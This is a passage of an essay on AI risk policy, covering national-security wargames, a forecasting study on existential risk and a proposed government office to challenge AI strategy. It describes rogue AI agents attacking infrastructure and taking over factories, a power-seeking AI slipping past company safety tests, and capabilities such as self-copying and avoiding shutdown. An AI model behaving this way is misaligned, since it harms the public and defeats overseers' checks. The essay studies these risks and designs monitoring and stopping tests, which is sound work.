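1. An expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has struck vehicles, drones, robots and power and water systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible.
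2. The players ask questions, discuss options and advise the president.
3. A week passes in the game. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, and that the agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.
4. The players advise the president again, then look back at their first advice.

Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The series has grown since then. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report ten runs of a scenario about an AI-made virus, with 119 participants. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,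 usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.)

### What players discover

In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can't prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the right response a week later.

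The players also looked for plans and couldn't find them. They wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first, but had only the government's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the United States could shut down its robots and automated systems on a large scale, and they did not know which ones were most dangerous.

Such gaps are probably the most reliable finding a game can produce, because an official can check afterwards whether a plan exists. Players can also agree on measures that make sense whoever is to blame. In these runs, they suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

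RAND's Two Moonshots scenario deals more directly with racing. Players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has built AGI and asks the government for help. In the six runs summarised in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

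So the players' advice followed their view of which danger was greater. The summary doesn't report that the game changed anyone's view, but it shows where they disagreed. How aggressive players wanted to be depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which a strategy of winning the race assumes. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last, so at least some of them didn't think it could yet.

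### What a game can't show

A game can't show how likely anything is. Suppose the designers of a game use dice that produce a hostile AI two times in three. Players lose 90 percent of games against a hostile AI and 10 percent of games with a friendly one:

games lost = (2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 10%) ≈ 63 percent

If the designers change the dice so that a hostile AI appears one time in six, the same players will lose only about 23 percent of games. Neither figure is evidence about the real world, so a minister who hears that "humanity lost most of our games" should ask who set the odds of a hostile AI.

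Other assumptions matter just as much. In one session of the AI Futures Project's game, a capable and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was the capable and worried one, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less influence, so it had little to offer the Americans. The game also began only about nine months before AI far surpassed humans, and an earlier start might have given China time to find a better strategy. One player on the design side thought China could have pressed harder even in the time it had.

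The second session did expose a specific weakness in the American companies' safety tests. They checked for outrageous behaviour, and the AI, which sought power but had some ethical limits, never did anything outrageous enough to fail them. This doesn't show that such an AI is likely, but a real company can check whether its tests would catch one.

The players in RAND's format all advise the American president, so nobody plays a Chinese leader who might do something the designers hadn't thought of. Paul Van Riper could embarrass the organisers of the Millennium Challenge war game because he commanded an enemy who could strike first.

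Stopping is also easier in a game, where nothing is at stake, so if officials agree to stop in one, it's weak evidence that they would really do so. It is much more worrying if they won't stop even in a game.

### Eight weeks of argument

Games last a few hours, and perhaps people need more time than that to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would settle the matter. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

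Researchers recruited 11 AI experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. For eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

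| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
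| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely moved towards each other, and some of that movement came from outside events rather than argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

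Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to many large animals when a cleverer species, humans, arrived.

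Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. To show how much a fairly good crux might matter, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who begins at 1 percent. The alarming answer would raise the sceptic's forecast to 3.4 percent, still far below 25, and the reassuring one would lower it to 0.4.

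The study has obvious weaknesses. The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. They recruited the worried group through staff at the project's funder and the wider effective altruism community, and that group spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics did. The study also dates from 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then.

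Later work has not made argument look much more effective. The peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg (2025), is titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates from the Lex Fridman podcast, divides each side's case into definitions, facts, beliefs about cause and effect, and moral views. It traces the dispute over existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect. Evidence can in principle correct such beliefs, which is encouraging in one way, since a moral disagreement might last forever.

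Some of the evidence came in 2026, when METR concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which is close to what the crux question covered. The institute could ask the same 22 people whether this finding changed their estimates. Rapid progress alone may not have changed them, because both groups already expected very capable AI this century and few measures of progress turned out to be strong cruxes.

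### If leaders won't change their minds

If 80 hours of careful reading and argument hardly changed the minds of people who forecast as a hobby, an hour's briefing probably won't change the mind of a president who has promised to win the AI race. But leaders may not need to agree about the chance of catastrophe to agree on a policy. One of the sceptics thought that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most of humanity dying were both "too damn high", and so called for the same policy.

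Suppose a safety measure would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes and cost a ten-thousandth as much as a catastrophe. It is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent, so both groups should support it, though for the sceptics it is only just worthwhile. Suppose a long pause would prevent half of all catastrophes but cost a hundredth as much as one. The pause is worth having only if the chance is above 2 percent, so the groups will keep disagreeing about it. A challenger who has little time with a leader should start with the measures that are worthwhile even by the leader's own estimates.

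Leaders may also be easier to persuade on narrower questions. Skilled hackers can find out in a few months whether they can steal a company's best model, whereas nobody can settle by next year whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100.

### Official challengers

Some governments have held exercises about AI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that a Canadian think tank ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon in April 2026, which brought together 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to speed up the army's use of AI agents for cyber defence. Faster adoption may well be a good idea, but an exercise meant to promote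 it is poorly suited to testing whether a government is moving too fast.

None of the official bodies described so far has the job of arguing against its own government's AI strategy. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, and the House of Commons committee that wrote to Anthropic was questioning a company. The American law on red team analysis would cover a report on China's AI programme but not the president's plan to beat China. Outsiders might not know if China's leaders had given anyone the job of challenging their AI strategy.

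People outside government do propose other strategies, but officials can ignore a published paper, however good it is. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This resembles Dayan's safety margin on the Golan Heights.

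### A design for a government

A government could set up a small challenge office with three teams. One would argue that its AI strategy is moving too fast and another that it is moving too slowly. Both should be made up of people who believe what they argue, since critics who are assigned a position do less good. A third team, with no position to defend, would report what it concluded from the same evidence.

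The head of government shouldn't choose the challengers alone. A committee of the legislature could appoint them, with the governing party and the opposition each choosing half of every team. Members would serve a single four-year term, so they wouldn't have to please anyone to be reappointed. People with shares in AI companies would have to sell them before joining.

The office would test the five claims behind a safe race separately, and a failed test would trigger a stopping condition:

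| Claim | Test | If the test goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will carry on whatever we do | Privately offer the main rival a joint slowdown with inspections | If the rival accepts, delay the next large training run while negotiating |
| We can get ahead and stay ahead | Pay hackers to try to steal a leading company's model | No larger model until a second attempt fails |
| We will use the lead for safety | Compare companies' safety promises with what they did | No new government contracts for a company that missed major goals |
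| We will notice failures in time | Plant 60 known failures among the records that monitors check | If the monitors miss more than three, the company's most capable agents work only under close human supervision |
| Our leaders will stop | Order an unannounced 48-hour halt to a training run | No new run until a drill succeeds |

Fixing the numbers before anyone knows the results matters more than which numbers are chosen. People outside the AI programme should set them, since self-imposed stopping rules did little in William Boulding's experiments. Many governments would also need new laws before they could order a private company to stop. Elected leaders should have the last word, so the head of government could override a stopping condition, but only by sending written reasons to the legislature within a week.

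The challengers would need to see the companies' unredacted risk assessments and secret intelligence about rivals. Without that access, they would be in the same position as the members of Parliament who asked for METR's missing evidence and didn't get it. They should also be able to speak to company employees without needing permission.

If the office made a major objection, the minister in charge of the AI strategy would have to answer it in writing within 14 days. The minister would either accept the objection and change the plan, or reject it and name the evidence that would change the minister's mind. If the minister did not answer, any decision the objection concerned would be postponed. This is stricter than Aman's 2008 rule, which the research division could ignore without consequences.

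Ministers would play a war game twice a year against an independent team that represents the rival government and is free to win. If that team won in the first hour, the organisers would record the defeat as a finding before restarting the game.

Everyone, including the minister's own officials, would give probabilities for the same set of questions, such as whether the hackers will succeed within 90 days. The office would score the answers with Brier scores. This allows a challenger to argue a case as forcefully as possible while still giving an honest number. Suppose a challenger privately thinks the hackers have a 20 percent chance but reports 60 percent to cause alarm:

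expected score for reporting 20% = 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

expected score for reporting 60% = 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.32

Lower scores are better, so exaggerating doubles the expected penalty. After about 50 questions, a reader could tell whose warnings deserve attention. The scores would be less useful on the largest question, because nobody knows how far to trust a group's forecast for 2100 on the grounds that it was right about 2030, a problem Rosenberg and colleagues raise.

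### Two ways it could go wrong

People who want a faster race could take over the office. Team B showed how a challenge can supply arguments for an arms race, and AI companies and defence officials would have good reasons to want their own people appointed. The opposition's share of the appointments would help prevent this, and so would the scores, because a team that kept exaggerating a rival's progress would gradually look foolish. But two parties that both wanted to race could still fill the office with people who agreed with them, so outside researchers should be able to add questions to the scored list. The government should also publish the stopping conditions so everyone can see if somebody weakens them.

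Testing the claims separately also makes it harder to misuse the common argument that governments should hurry when a rival is close. Suppose the office finds that a rival is two months behind, not ten as ministers had thought. Ministers will probably take this as a reason to hurry, but it also leaves them eight months less to spend on safety, so they have less reason to believe they can race safely.

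A government could also use the office as cover, by deciding to fund a huge new AI programme and then inviting the challengers to object so that it could tell the public it had listened to every point of view. Johnson's advisers did something similar with George Ball. To make this harder, the challenge should finish before any public announcement. Before it starts, each minister involved should state in a sealed letter to the legislature's committee what result would make them oppose the programme. A minister could invent an impossible condition, but would have to defend it when the committee opened the letter.

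After a couple of years, the records would show whether the office mattered. If the challengers had forecast worse than the officials, ministers were probably right to ignore them. If the challengers had forecast better and no plan had changed, the legislature would have good reason to conclude that the government was using the office as cover.

All this would take time to set up, and there isn't much time if the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right. A government that took their forecast seriously could start with the hackers, the planted failures and the 48-hour halt, and appoint the three teams later.
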